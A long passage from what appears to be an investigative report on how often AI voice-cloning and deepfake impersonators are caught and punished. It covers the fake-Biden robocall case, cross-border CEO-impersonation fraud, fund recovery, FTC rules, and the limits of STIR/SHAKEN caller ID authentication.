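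The League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, had meanwhile sued Kramer and all three companies in March 2024, together with three New Hampshire voters who had received the call. The claims against Lingo ended by agreement in March 2025. Voice Broadcasting and Life settled that May in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Consent Judgment* (2025). They acknowledged that the calls could have intimidated voters, and promised to:

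- obtain a signed statement from the client for every number that a campaign displays, and check automatically that the number and the client match
- have an employee listen to each recording before any calls go out
- cancel the contract without a refund if the review finds spoofing or intimidation, refuse that client's business in future and alert the authorities.

The judgment required no payment, and each side covered its own legal costs. However, the court can punish the companies for contempt if they break their promises.

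Of all the changes, the requirement to listen to recordings is the most likely to catch a cloned politician. A dishonest client like Kramer could sign a false statement, but anyone who listened to his recording would have heard the president telling people not to vote. The job had also come from a consultant who gave less than a day's notice of the number to display. With Kramer's permission, Voice Broadcasting had even added a sentence to the recording telling listeners to call Sullivan's number to be taken off the list. Kramer said that the company knew nothing of the deception, a claim that the listening requirement makes harder to make in future cases.

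### Why the jury acquitted Kramer

New Hampshire prosecutors charged Kramer with 11 felony counts of voter suppression, each carrying up to seven years in prison, and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate, each carrying up to one year. County attorneys across the state brought the charges, and the courts combined them into a single trial, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*. In June 2025 the jury acquitted him on all 22 counts, even though he admitted arranging the calls.

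Kramer's defence was mostly that the laws did not cover what he had done. His lawyers argued that the voter suppression law did not apply because the primary was an unsanctioned straw poll. The Democratic National Committee, at Biden's request, had taken away New Hampshire's traditional early place in the primary calendar, but the state voted early anyway. The lawyers also argued that Kramer had not impersonated a candidate, because the message never gave Biden's name and Biden had not declared himself a candidate in that primary. Prosecutors answered that the calls were an attack on the integrity of the primary (Ramer 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*).

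Kramer also told the jurors that he had meant to warn the country about AI, and called the robocall his "one good deed this year". That explanation fits poorly with his request for silence at the time and with the magician's statement that Kramer had also asked him to delete their emails. A jury gives no reasons, so nobody outside it knows whether the legal arguments or the story about a warning persuaded it.

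Prosecutors had a confession and a complete record of the calls, but they lost under statutes that left room for argument about what counts as an election and who counts as a candidate. The acquittal therefore shows little about the evidence or about AI. Legislators can close these gaps in the statutes with a law that covers deceptive imitation of any public figure in any public vote. A new law would not apply to Kramer's calls, because the US Constitution prohibits retroactive criminal laws.

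### The $22,500 judgment

Kramer never answered the League's lawsuit, so the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire entered a default, which means that it treated the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true. In the court's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), Magistrate Judge Talesha Saint-Marc found that Kramer had violated the robocall law, the Voting Rights Act and two state laws on political messages. His acquittal did not prevent this, because a civil claim needs only a preponderance of the evidence, not the proof beyond a reasonable doubt that a criminal conviction requires.

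The calculation started at $2,500 for each of the three voters, made up of $500 under the robocall law and $1,000 under each of the two state laws. Saint-Marc tripled this to $7,500 because Kramer had acted knowingly, and cited the FCC's findings as persuasive evidence of that. The unpaid fine therefore had a small practical effect, helping to add $15,000 in total to what Kramer owes the voters.

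On 21 November 2025 the court ordered Kramer to pay the $22,500 and permanently barred him nationwide from arranging coercive robocalls to voters, faking a person's voice in automated election calls without consent, or spoofing numbers in election calls. He told reporters he would not pay. "I never responded to them because I was already acquitted on 22 counts," he wrote in an email quoted by Insurance Journal.

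Unlike the FCC's fine, this is a real debt that the plaintiffs can ask the court to enforce. Their lawyers said in December 2025 that they would consider further action. Collecting $22,500 across state lines may cost more than the plaintiffs would recover, although the League seems to have valued the injunction more than the money. If Kramer repeats the calls, a judge can punish him for contempt without a new trial over the meaning of "candidate".

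The outcome is a weak precedent because nobody argued the other side, though the League of Women Voters called it a critical one. Courts disagree about whether private citizens can sue under the relevant part of the Voting Rights Act, and Saint-Marc assumed they could without deciding the question.

### Did the penalties deter anyone?

Enforcement arguably worked. Three companies that carried the calls are now subject to checks that a regulator or a court can enforce, and Kramer faces contempt proceedings if he tries again. It is also possible that nobody has copied him, as no other robocall campaign on this scale using a cloned voice against American voters has become widely known since.

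The lack of reported repeats since the penalties is poor evidence of deterrence. There was only one such campaign before the penalties, so there is no earlier rate to compare against. Others may have concluded that the method fails, since Biden won the primary on write-in votes and all three of the voters who sued had recognised the fake and voted anyway. A person who wants to spread a fake recording can also post it on social media, without hiring a calling company that keeps records.

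The FCC has better numbers for its orders against phone companies that carry illegal calls. In announcing Kramer's proposed fine, the FCC (2024) credited such actions with a 99% drop in robocalls about car warranties and an 88% drop in one month in calls about student loans. These figures count attempts, but they come from the agency that took the action and have no comparison group. Each also covers only one subject, so the warranty figure would show the same drop if callers had switched to another pretext.

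Kramer has paid nothing. The fines and damages in the case total just over $7 million, and the only part anyone has agreed to pay is Lingo's $1 million. But he spent a year under indictment, faced decades in prison if convicted, and was named in the national news as the man behind the calls. For a consultant who depends on his reputation, that may be a heavier penalty than a fine he can ignore. Other consultants will have noticed both the charges and his acquittal.

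On balance, the case is better evidence for pressure on companies than for punishment of organisers. Lingo settled within seven months of the calls because it could not do business without the FCC's tolerance, while Kramer has paid nothing in nearly three years. Even the success with Lingo depended on favourable conditions. The message imitated a president, which guaranteed a fast investigation, and every company in the chain was American and answered its subpoenas or the traceback group's questions. A caller abroad who clones a daughter's voice and rings one mother attracts far less attention, and the trail may end at a foreign phone company that has no duty to reply.

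## How often are impersonators caught, and how do countries compare?

Investigators found Steve Kramer within weeks because he had bought his calls from American companies that kept records. But many impersonators work from another country. Fraud statistics give a first idea of how likely they are to avoid being caught.

### How many frauds lead to a charge?

England and Wales have some of the clearest figures. The National Audit Office, which examines British public spending, reported in *Progress combatting fraud* (2022) that 4,816 fraud offences led to a charge or summons in the year to March 2022, down from 6,402 five years earlier. Police and industry bodies recorded more than 900,000 frauds that year, so roughly one recorded fraud in 200 led to a charge. The rate for other recorded crime was about 5.6%, ten times as high. Based on the national crime survey, which includes unreported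 frauds, there were about 4.5 million frauds against adults, so only about one in a thousand led to a charge, and fewer still led to a conviction and any repayment.

These ratios are rough because charges often come a year or more after the offence, the survey leaves out fraud against companies, and one investigation can account for hundreds of reports. The United States has no official equivalent, because the FBI publishes the complaints it receives but not the share that lead to a charge. Third Way, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2018 that fewer than three in a thousand reported cyber incidents led to an arrest.

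No country seems to publish a charge rate for AI-enabled impersonation. The FBI labelled 22,364 complaints in 2025 as involving AI. If American prosecutors had convicted a hundred people over those complaints, far more than the publicly known cases, that would still be about one conviction for every 220 complaints.

A low charge rate matters less if a few groups commit most of the fraud. The FBI recorded $30 million in AI-labelled losses to business email compromise in 2025. Prosecutors in New York now accuse a single network of taking $129 million in about 20 months, partly from foreign companies. If a quarter of that came from American firms in 2025, this network would account for the whole AI-labelled total. Either a few offenders do much of the damage, or the label misses many of the losses, or both.

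### Ten cases compared

The table lists cases since 2023 that police, prosecutors or journalists have described in enough detail to compare. "None known" means that no arrest, recovery or penalty has become public.

| Case | Date of offence | Arrest or judgment | Loss | Recovered | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face-swapped video call, Baotou, China | April 2023 | None known | 4.3 million yuan | 3.4 million yuan | None known |
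| Face-swapped video call, Kerala, India | July 2023 | Arrests from late 2023 | 40,000 rupees | Police froze the money | None known |
| Arup, Hong Kong | January 2024 | None known | HK$200 million | None known | None known |
| School principal's voice, Maryland | January 2024 | Arrest April 2024, sentence April 2025 | No money taken | – | 4 months in jail |
| New York indictment | July 2024 to February 2026 | Arrests June to September 2026 | $129 million (alleged) | None known | Extradition pending |
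| Italian defence minister's voice | February 2025 | None known | Nearly €1 million | Nearly all | None known |
| Fake executives on a video call, Singapore | March 2025 | None known | $499,000 | Nearly all | None known |
| Marco Rubio and Susie Wiles | Spring and summer 2025 | None known | None known | – | None known |
| Fideuram, Italy | February 2026 | One suspect under investigation | €95 million | About €53 million | None |
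| Streamer's voice, Florida | – | Sentence November 2026 | $260,000 | None known | 47 months in prison |

The sample is biased. Police like to announce recoveries, while companies that lose money have reasons to keep quiet. Small losses to families hardly appear because they rarely become cases.

Still, only two of the ten cases have led to a known sentence, and in both the offender lived in the United States. Money was recovered more often than an offender was imprisoned.

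### Who goes to prison?

David Anthony Sanchez of Port St. Lucie, Florida, received the longer of the two sentences. According to the Department of Justice's *Port St. Lucie Man Sentenced to 47 Months in Prison* (2026), Sanchez posed as N3ON, a popular online streamer, to the organisers of a memecoin, a cryptocurrency that trades mainly on its popularity. He set up accounts imitating the streamer's, signed agreements in N3ON's name and sent an AI-generated voice recording confirming that N3ON would promote the coin. The organisers transferred about $260,000 in cryptocurrency, much of which Sanchez converted into dollars and spent on himself.

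He pleaded guilty to money laundering and aggravated identity theft. Under federal law, aggravated identity theft adds a fixed two years to any other sentence, so about half of his 47 months comes from using a real person's identity. Prosecutors did not need a law about AI because existing statutes already cover posing as someone for money. That makes fraud cases easier to win than the New Hampshire robocall case, where the jury acquitted Kramer of offences with narrower definitions.

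In the Maryland case, which did not involve money, a recording spread online in January 2024 in which the principal of Pikesville High School, near Baltimore, appeared to make racist and antisemitic remarks. Police concluded that the school's athletics director had made it with AI, and arrested him in April. A year later he accepted a plea deal, conceding that the evidence was sufficient to convict him but not admitting guilt. A judge sentenced him to four months in jail for disturbing the operation of a school. The charge poorly reflected the harm to the principal, who had received threats and needed police protection.

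Both men dealt with people who could point investigators towards them, and used accounts that American companies could trace. Police could also trace the money in the Kerala case. A retired man in Kozhikode sent 40,000 rupees (about $490) after a video call from what looked like a former colleague. Police followed the payment to an Indian bank account, froze it, and within months had made arrests in other Indian states. The money never left India, and the suspects lived there. The sum was less than a tenth of what Deborah Del Mastro lost, so the size of the loss doesn't fully explain which cases police solve.

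### Can prosecutors reach across borders?

The most ambitious prosecution so far is in Manhattan, where federal prosecutors unsealed an indictment against Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit on 5 November 2026. They allege that the men and their associates impersonated chief executives and lawyers at large law firms between July 2024 and February 2026, according to ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026). No court has yet tested the allegations, and all three are presumed innocent.

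As prosecutors describe it, the scheme went roughly as follows:

1. An employee, often in accounts, received an email that seemed to come from the chief executive, asking for help with a confidential deal. Sometimes a document arrived for electronic signature.
2. The network arranged a phone or video call and used AI to copy the chief executive's voice, and in some cases the face.
3. The "chief executive" sent the employee to an outside lawyer who was supposedly working on the deal. The lawyer was an impostor too. Soall, prosecutors say, usually played British lawyers and kept a handwritten script with lines to stop employees from talking to colleagues.
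4. The "lawyer" gave the details of an account, and the employee wired the money. The network then converted it into cryptocurrency.

The second impostor posed as someone the employee could check with, so checking led back to the fraudsters. ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026) reported from the court documents that the network approached thousands of companies this way.

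Prosecutors list losses for six victims, including two hospital systems, a Rhode Island bank and a British financial technology company. Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026), a blog post that closely follows the prosecutors' release, adds these up to $31.9 million, a quarter of the alleged total. In the release, prosecutors call the technology "super intelligence" but name none of the tools. Any evidence that AI, rather than good acting and forged emails, fooled these employees will have to come out at trial.

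Spanish police arrested Soall on 17 June and Hazan on 5 August, and British police arrested Sheetrit on 7 September. The first arrest came almost two years after the first alleged offence and about four months after the last. That is quick for international fraud, but the network had 20 months to operate. The payments went to accounts in nine countries, including Greece, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and China, so investigators probably had to request records from several governments.

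The place of arrest matters as much as the evidence. Spain and Britain have extradition treaties with the United States, but China and the Emirates do not. Police detained Sheetrit in Britain, though Edelson (2026) reports in *Fake CEOs, stolen millions* that he also lives in the Emirates. Even with a treaty, extradition can take years if a suspect contests it. Greig (2026) reports in *CEO-spoofing scammers indicted for using AI* that the three extradition requests were pending in November and that each defendant faces a combined maximum sentence of 104 years. Judges hardly ever impose such totals for fraud.

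American prosecutors have brought suspects from further away. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ghanaian Nationals Extradited for Roles in $100M Romance and Wire Fraud Ring* describes a group accused of taking more than $100 million through fake romances and business email compromise. Ghana extradited three of the four accused to New York in August 2025, and the fourth remained at large. The published allegations do not involve AI. In the same year, largely after Canadian police raided call centres around Montreal, prosecutors in Vermont charged 25 Canadians over a "grandparent scam" that had taken more than $21 million from older Americans. This case is the closest parallel to the call Del Mastro received, and its callers relied on scripts and stolen personal data.

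Each of these cases involved total losses of more than $20 million. Prosecutors can justify years of work across several countries for losses that large, and bigger networks leave more evidence. The likelihood of arrest therefore rises with the amount stolen, and is lower for a caller who takes $5,400 at a time and stays small.

It is hard to say whether the New York case will deter others. Hazan was convicted in the same federal court in 2008 of conspiracy to commit bank fraud. Prosecutors say he has since boasted of laundering more than $400 million in three years. If that is true, his 2008 conviction did not deter him.

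### Why does money come back more often than offenders go to prison?

In October 2024 an employee of a New York investment firm authorised a payment of $2.85 million to the alleged network. Edelson reports that the firm's operations department stopped it at the last moment, which didn't require knowing who the caller was. Recovering money that has already left also doesn't require identifying the caller first, because a bank can hold a payment long before police can name a suspect.

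The largest case is the fraud against Fideuram, the private banking arm of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. This is the private bank that Cole says lost $108 million. In February 2026 its chairman, Paolo Molesini, received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Intesa's chief executive, asking for urgent help with a foreign deal. A caller then posed as the managing partner of an international law firm's Italian office. Molesini knew the partner and recognised his voice, according to il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026), but the voice was a clone. Emails that appeared to come from the law firm supplied the account details, and the finance director sent about €95 million abroad, mostly to China and Hong Kong.

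After Fideuram's internal controls raised the alarm, the bank contacted other banks directly. One in China blocked more than €40 million and returned it. Milan prosecutors, working with colleagues in Lisbon through Eurojust, the EU agency for cooperation between prosecutors, found another €13 million in a Portuguese bank, and a judge seized the money. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) puts the total recovered at about €53 million, or 56% of the stolen money. At least €36 million had already been converted into cryptocurrency. The reported figures do not account for about €6 million.

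Investigators traced €4 million of the missing money through accounts in Malta, then Luxembourg and the Netherlands, then a Canadian money-transfer platform, and finally to two Bitcoin wallets. They linked the wallets to a 48-year-old Israeli man but doubt whether he exists under that name, according to Zazoom's *Truffa Fideuram indagato un 48enne israeliano* (2026), a repost of a Corriere della Sera report. Each transfer may have taken the offenders minutes, but Italian prosecutors need a formal request to a foreign authority at each step, so the trail quickly becomes hard to follow. The bank does not seem to expect to recover the rest. Its accounts for the first half of 2026 include a €38 million provision for unusual costs, compared with none a year earlier, according to Zazoom's *Truffato l'ex presidente di Fideuram Spillati 95 milioni con IA e Whatsapp* (2026).

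The method closely resembles the one that the New York prosecutors describe, including the fake lawyer, and the alleged offences ended in the same month. No published account connects the two cases, and the Milan suspect's reported age doesn't match that of any of the three defendants.

Fideuram did not disclose the fraud, which became public only when Corriere della Sera reported it in September. Molesini had resigned in March for what the bank called personal reasons. Neither he nor any other executive is under investigation. The bank's silence may have protected its reputation, but it also kept a detailed warning about the fake-lawyer method from other companies for seven months.

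An earlier, smaller case in Italy had a better result. In February 2025 wealthy Italians began receiving calls from what sounded like Guido Crosetto, the defence minister, or his staff, who asked for money to free journalists held hostage in the Middle East. The hostages did not exist. Massimo Moratti, a former owner of the football club Inter Milan, sent two payments of just over €470,000 each to a Dutch account. L'Unione Sarda's *Fraud in the name of Minister Crosetto* reported about a week after the calls that the authorities had blocked and recovered the money. Moratti got nearly all of it back because it was still in the Dutch account. Two other families, the Berettas and the owners of the Menarini drug company, also complained to prosecutors in Milan, according to L'Unione Sarda's *The scam in the name of Crosetto*. No arrests have become public.

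In Singapore in March 2025, the finance director of a multinational sent $499,000 after a video call with people who appeared to be the chief executive and other colleagues. The callers then asked for another $1.4 million, which made the director suspicious. Without that second request, they might have kept the first payment. Singapore police worked with police in Hong Kong, where most of the money had gone, to secure nearly all of it within days.

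The victim in Baotou, a city in northern China, acted even faster. He sent 4.3 million yuan (about $620,000) after a ten-minute video call with an impostor who used face-swapping to pose as his friend, then phoned the real friend. Police and the bank stopped 3.4 million yuan, or 78%.

The Arup worker took about a week to check with head office. By then the Hong Kong office had made 15 transfers to five accounts in Hong Kong. Hong Kong has a police unit that specialises in stopping such payments, but no recovery has become public. Police said the other people on the call were fakes made beforehand from public video and audio of the real staff, so a question that required a reply might have exposed them. The four recoveries and the Arup loss suggest that the time between payment and alarm matters more than the distance the money travels, but five cases are too few to establish this firmly.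 Differences between countries' freezing systems also affect whether money is recovered.

These recoveries reduced the fraudsters' gains but punished no one. Someone who expects to lose 56% of the proceeds has less reason to attempt a fraud, but €36 million is still a very large return for a few messages and a call.

### What happens when there is no money to follow?

In May 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that someone had been impersonating Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, in texts and calls to senators, governors and business leaders. Some people who took the calls thought the voice was hers. Two months later the Washington Post obtained a State Department cable about a second impersonator, who had used AI to imitate Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, in voice and text messages on the app Signal. That person had contacted at least five people, including three foreign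 ministers.

The FBI investigated, but no charge over either campaign has become public. Impersonating a federal official to obtain something of value can bring up to three years in prison. In December 2025 the bureau warned that people were still impersonating senior officials and that the activity dated back to 2023.

Lack of interest cannot explain this result, because the victims had influence and the offences embarrassed the government. Investigators lacked the two most useful trails for finding an impersonator, which are bank records and phone company records. The impersonators seem to have wanted access or information, so there was no bank account to follow. They also sent their messages through an encrypted app, which has none of the billing records that let investigators trace Kramer's calls to him.

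### What has the Federal Trade Commission's rule achieved?

American regulators can also sue impersonators without a criminal trial. In 2021 the Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the FTC could not use its usual route to federal court to make fraudsters repay victims. A rule that took effect in April 2024 partly restored that power. It prohibits posing as a government agency or a business, and lets the FTC seek refunds and civil penalties, which were just over $53,000 per violation in 2025.

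The FTC says it brought five cases under its impersonation rule in the first year. Some were against companies that sold student-loan relief while posing as the US Department of Education or claiming a link to it. The defendants were conventional operations with offices, bank accounts and staff in the United States, so regulators could find them and courts could freeze their assets. The cases did not depend on cloned voices.

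The FTC has given no total for money returned under the rule. All its actions combined led to about $340 million in refunds in 2024, while Americans reported losing nearly $3 billion to imposters that year. Even if all the refunds had gone to impersonation victims, they would have covered about 11% of the reported losses.

The rule also doesn't cover a caller who pretends to be a kidnapped daughter, because that caller is impersonating neither a business nor a government agency. In February 2024 the FTC proposed extending the rule to cover the impersonation of individuals, citing AI as a reason, but it had not adopted the extension by the end of 2025. The extension would let the FTC seek penalties from such a caller, but it would first have to find one with assets that an American court could reach.

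### Does it help to prosecute suppliers?

British police have had more success against services that sell to fraudsters. iSpoof, a website that let customers display any phone number as their caller ID, closed in November 2022 after an international operation. Its founder, Tejay Fletcher, was jailed for 13 years and four months in May 2023, far longer than either sentence in the table.

A second platform, Russian Coms, was already running. Its customers paid £1,200 to £1,400 in cryptocurrency for six months of encrypted calls, false numbers and voice-changing software. They made more than 1.8 million calls aimed at about 170,000 victims, often posing as a bank's fraud department, according to SC Media's *5 charged in UK investigation into Russian Coms scam platform* (2026). Britain's National Crime Agency shut the platform down in 2024. Police have since arrested hundreds of people across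 the country, and prosecutors charged five in July 2026.

Seizing one supplier gives police a list of customers, so each arrest takes less work than in an investigation that starts from a single victim. But the demand remains. Russian Coms went on selling for more than a year after iSpoof closed, just as smaller booters replaced the ones the FBI had seized. Police published totals for each platform but no national count of spoofed calls before and after, so nobody can say how far fraud fell. Neither platform's customers needed voice cloning to deceive people on this scale.

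### What did the scam-centre raids reveal about AI?

The largest numbers of arrests come from raids on scam centres, where staff work in shifts through lists of victims. In April 2026 police in Dubai arrested 275 people and Thai police arrested one, in an operation with the FBI and China's Ministry of Public Security that broke up at least nine centres. American prosecutors charged six people, two of whom were still at large, according to the IRS's *Coordinated takedown of scam centers leads to at least 276 arrests* (2026). The accused allegedly befriended or romanced victims online, then persuaded them to put money into fake cryptocurrency platforms.

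The announcement does not mention AI, but that is only weak evidence that the centres did not use it. Wire fraud is the same offence whether a person or a chatbot writes the messages, so prosecutors gain little by proving which it was. The raids confirmed that this kind of fraud still employs many people, but they cannot show how much of the conversation is now automated unless police examine the seized computers and publish what they find.

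In October 2024, Hong Kong police arrested 27 people accused of taking about $46 million from men across Asia through fake romances. The group had recruited digital media graduates and used AI to make its staff look like attractive women on video calls. Because police explained how the deception worked, this case is better evidence of AI use than the much larger operation in Dubai.

The broadest count comes from China's Ministry of Public Security, which said in August 2023 that police had solved 79 cases involving AI face-swapping and arrested 515 suspects. The ministry did not say how many suspects were convicted, or how many had impersonated someone to deceive a victim rather than used a false face to pass an automatic identity check. The figures are therefore too vague to compare with the British charge rate.

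China has also imposed the heaviest penalties. In September 2025 a court in Wenzhou sentenced to death 11 members of a family syndicate that ran scam compounds in northern Myanmar, for crimes that included fraud and killing workers. Researchers cannot separate the effect of those sentences from the effects of the military offensive that had already driven the syndicate out and the growth of compounds elsewhere in the region.

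Arrest totals also need care because some of the people detained in a raid may be victims themselves. The UN human rights office estimated in 2023 that criminals were forcing at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia to run online scams. A total of 276 arrests equals about one in 800 of those people, and managers who lose a building can recruit again.

Investigators may have prevented more losses by telephoning victims. Since 2024 the FBI has used its scam-centre investigations to identify people who are still sending money, and has warned almost 9,000 of them. It estimates that this saved them $562 million, about $62,000 each. The estimate depends on the FBI's assumption about how much they would otherwise have sent. But most of these victims had not yet realised they were being deceived, and a call could reach them while their money was still in the bank.

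## Does caller ID authentication stop impersonators?

Caller ID authentication has not stopped impersonators, though it probably makes caller ID spoofing harder. Phone companies can act before an impersonator's call connects, and since mid-2021 the largest American ones have had to sign callers' numbers under a set of technical standards called STIR/SHAKEN. But many calls arrive unsigned, some companies sign almost anything a paying customer sends, and a caller who rents a number doesn't need to spoof one.

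### How do phone companies sign a call?

The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal to tighten the rules, describes the process. In outline it works like this:

1. Permission. The phone company obtains a token from iconectiv, the firm that administers the system. An industry board, the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority, sets the conditions. The company exchanges the token for a digital certificate from one of 11 approved certification authorities. Certificates expire, so the company needs a valid token each time it renews.
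2. Grading. A customer dials. The originating company decides how much it knows about the customer and the customer's right to the number, and gives the call an attestation of A, B or C.
3. Signing. The company puts the displayed number, the dialled number, the time and the grade into a short data record, and signs the record with a private key. Nobody can copy the signature onto another call, because it covers the dialled number and the time.
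4. Travel. The record travels inside the message that sets up the call, from one phone company to the next.
5. Verification. The receiving company uses the matching public key to confirm who signed the record and that nobody has altered it.
6. Decision. The receiving company can feed the grade into its call analytics, software that also weighs calling patterns, and then connect the call, label it as likely spam or block it.

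The grades have fixed criteria:

- A means that the company put the call onto the network, can identify the customer and has verified that the customer is entitled to the number.
- B means that the company put the call onto the network and can identify the customer, but has not verified the right to the number.
- C means that the company cannot meet those criteria, usually because it is passing on a call from abroad and has no relationship with the caller.

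### What does an A grade prove?

Suppose an offender has cloned a daughter's voice and wants to call her mother. The table gives the grade the call should receive if every company follows the standard.

| How the offender calls | Correct grade | Effect on the offender |
|---|---|---|
| Through a US phone company, displaying the daughter's number | B | The mother's phone company may label or block the call |
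| Through a US phone company, displaying a number rented from it | A | None |
| From abroad, through a US company that brings in foreign calls | C | The call may get a warning label, as honest foreign calls may too |
| From abroad, through a "SIM box" in the United States | A | None |
| Through a messaging app | None | None, because the call never enters the phone network |

A SIM box is a device that holds many ordinary SIM cards and makes calls from elsewhere look as if they began on a local carrier's network. TNS (2026), which sells call analytics to carriers, lists SIM boxes as one way fraudulent calls get an A-level attestation.

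An A grade is therefore evidence about a number and the account behind it. The account holder may have signed up with false documents or lent the phone to someone else. The phone company does not check who is speaking, or whether the voice is human. If the man who called Deborah Del Mastro had rented his number from an American phone company, an A would have been the correct grade for his call.

The grade would be more useful for familiar numbers. If nearly all calls were signed and companies graded honestly, a call with an A from the daughter's own number would almost certainly come from her phone or account, and a call without one would deserve suspicion. But many calls arrive unsigned, and some companies grade dishonestly.

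### Why do so many calls arrive unsigned?

In 2025, 85% of calls between the seven largest American carriers carried a signature, compared with 17.5% of calls between smaller carriers, according to TNS. The largest carriers had already reached 85% in 2023 (TNS, 2024), so their progress seems to have stalled.

TransNexus, which sells software for signing calls and blocking robocalls, measures the share of calls its customers receive from other phone companies that are signed. The share was 42.7% in *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from March 2026* (2026), 54.3% in *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from July 2026* (2026) and 54.8%, the highest so far, in *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026). Both firms earn money from anti-robocall services, so they have an interest in showing that gaps remain. Their figures differ so much because they measure different networks. Even in TransNexus's sample, which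 shows the better recent trend, almost half the calls still arrive without a signature to verify.

The main cause is old equipment. A signature can travel only in the set-up message of an internet-based call. Older telephone networks send call details over a separate signalling system that has no place for it. If any part of a call's route uses an older network, the signature is lost. The next company on an internet-based network can sign the call again, but it doesn't know the caller, so it can give the call only a C.

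Eight of the organisations that advised the FCC on how well signing works blamed these older links, according to TransNexus' *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy*. TNS, which sells small carriers a service that moves them to internet-based networks, says they replace the equipment slowly because they are short of money and technical staff.

Companies that sign calls can hide their role by routing the calls over older links, which strips out the evidence of who signed. TransNexus suspects in *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from November 2025* (2025) that some do this deliberately, but it has not proved it.

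### Do companies give out A grades falsely?

According to TransNexus, the ten companies with the highest share of robocalls among their signed calls gave 98.6% of those signed calls an A in July 2026. In August the figure was 71%, with another 27% graded C. TransNexus doesn't explain the change. The ranking covers only ten companies and may include different ones each month, so one new company could account for the drop.

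An A on an illegal call may be correct, because a fraudster who rents a thousand numbers is entitled to display them. Figures on illegal calls with an A therefore don't by themselves prove false grading, though people in the industry often cite them as proof. The FCC quotes another such figure from Numeracle, a company that sells caller-identity services, which says that 48% of illegal calls carry an A.

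Carriers give an A to some calls that cannot deserve it. TNS examined calls that displayed invalid numbers in the first half of 2025. No caller is entitled to use an invalid number, yet certain top-tier carriers had given an A to about 8% of these calls, and other carriers to 57%. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and found that more than half had an A or a B. A phone company may properly give a B to a spoofed call, so that share overstates how many calls were graded wrongly, but it confirms that the kind of call used to impersonate a bank often gets a good grade.

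A receiving company is still right to treat C-graded calls with more suspicion than A-graded ones. In July, 8.7% of the C-graded calls in TransNexus's data were robocalls, compared with 1.7% of the A-graded ones. But so many more calls are graded A that, on these figures, a company that let all of them through would let through over a third of all signed robocalls.

False grades have several causes. The technical standard lets each phone company decide what counts as a right to use a number, and Lingo, which signed the fake Biden calls, had relied on its customer's word. The company that puts a call on the network may not have supplied the number, or may know only a reseller, not the person calling. Phone companies are also paid by the volume of calls, so they lose money when they refuse a doubtful customer.

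Few companies have been penalized for grading calls incorrectly. The Governance Authority told FCC staff that it had never permanently withdrawn a token on its own initiative, except from companies that had not paid their fees or supplied revenue data. It has withdrawn tokens after FCC action, and says that other companies corrected their grading after complaints. As far as the FCC knows, the Authority has never suspended or removed a certification authority.

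Until recently a company could also conceal its role by having its calls signed with another firm's certificate. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2025), a final rule that took effect that September, still lets a company hire another firm to do the technical work of signing, but requires the company to choose the attestation grade itself and use its own certificate. Investigators can now see which company chose the grade.

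### Has spoofing become rarer?

The FCC must report to Congress every three years on how well caller ID authentication works. Its 2022 report found that signing was effective at authenticating caller ID information, according to TransNexus' *FCC sends STIR/SHAKEN report to U.S. Congress*. A system can do this without preventing any fraud. For the next report, the agency asked whether it should also consider the effect on illegally spoofed calls or on illegal robocalls in general, according to the law firm Mintz's *Telephone and Texting Compliance News* (2025).

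The second triennial report, published in 2025, acknowledged that companies give calls improper grades. It also found that receiving companies use the grades in their analytics, so a wrong grade can contribute to blocking a legitimate call or letting a fraudulent one through. The FCC relied on these findings when it proposed new rules in 2026.

Complaints are a rough measure of the effect on the public. The table shows three of the four complaint categories in the FCC's *Robocalls and Transmission of Misleading or Inaccurate Caller Identification Information* (2025), an annual report to Congress.

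| Year | Spoofed caller ID | Recorded or artificial voice, automatic dialling, faxes | Sales calls to numbers on the Do Not Call list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 53,763 | 38,657 | 92,043 |
| 2021 | 57,075 | 46,189 | 97,677 |
| 2022 | 39,744 | 39,436 | 70,753 |
| 2023 | 31,594 | 31,042 | 57,917 |
| 2024 | 29,180 | 33,137 | 73,028 |

Spoofing complaints fell by 49% between 2021, when the largest carriers had to start signing calls, and 2024. The other two categories fell by 28% and 25%, and both rose again in 2024 while spoofing complaints kept falling. We would expect this pattern if signing had made spoofing harder, but the evidence is weak because people often cannot tell that a number is false, and the FCC may count one complaint in several categories.

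The pattern also fits callers switching from spoofing numbers to renting them. When the FCC (2025) tightened its rules on phone numbers that December, it said that robocallers obtain large quantities of numbers to get around its protections. Callers who use rented numbers aren't spoofing, and their calls may qualify for an A-level attestation. Renting has drawbacks for the offender, though, because the phone company has a customer record and the call can no longer display the number of the victim's bank or daughter.

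Americans received 40.8 billion robocalls in the first nine months of 2025, about 5% more than in the same period of 2024, according to YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Under 4.1 Billion Robocalls in September 2025* (2025). YouMail sells call-blocking services, and its count includes lawful calls such as appointment reminders. The FTC, which takes far more complaints than the FCC, received over 2.6 million about unwanted sales calls in its 2025 financial year, more than the year before, according to Pena's *Robocall complaints rose in FY 2025, biennial report says* (2026).

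### What does a traceback achieve?

Signing also helps the Industry Traceback Group, the phone companies' consortium that traced the fake Biden calls to Lingo. The group asks each company on a call's route which company passed it the call, until it finds where the call originated or can trace it no further. Investigators once needed a separate subpoena for each company. Since January 2024, American phone companies have had to answer the group's requests within 24 hours.

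In 2024 the group began 3,606 tracebacks of suspected illegal robocalls, slightly fewer than the year before. Tracebacks of live calls, which are relevant to fraud where a person speaks to the victim, more than doubled, from 607 to 1,408. In 69% of completed tracebacks the originating company warned or cut off the caller, down from 84% in 2023. These percentages combine warnings with disconnections, which are very different penalties.

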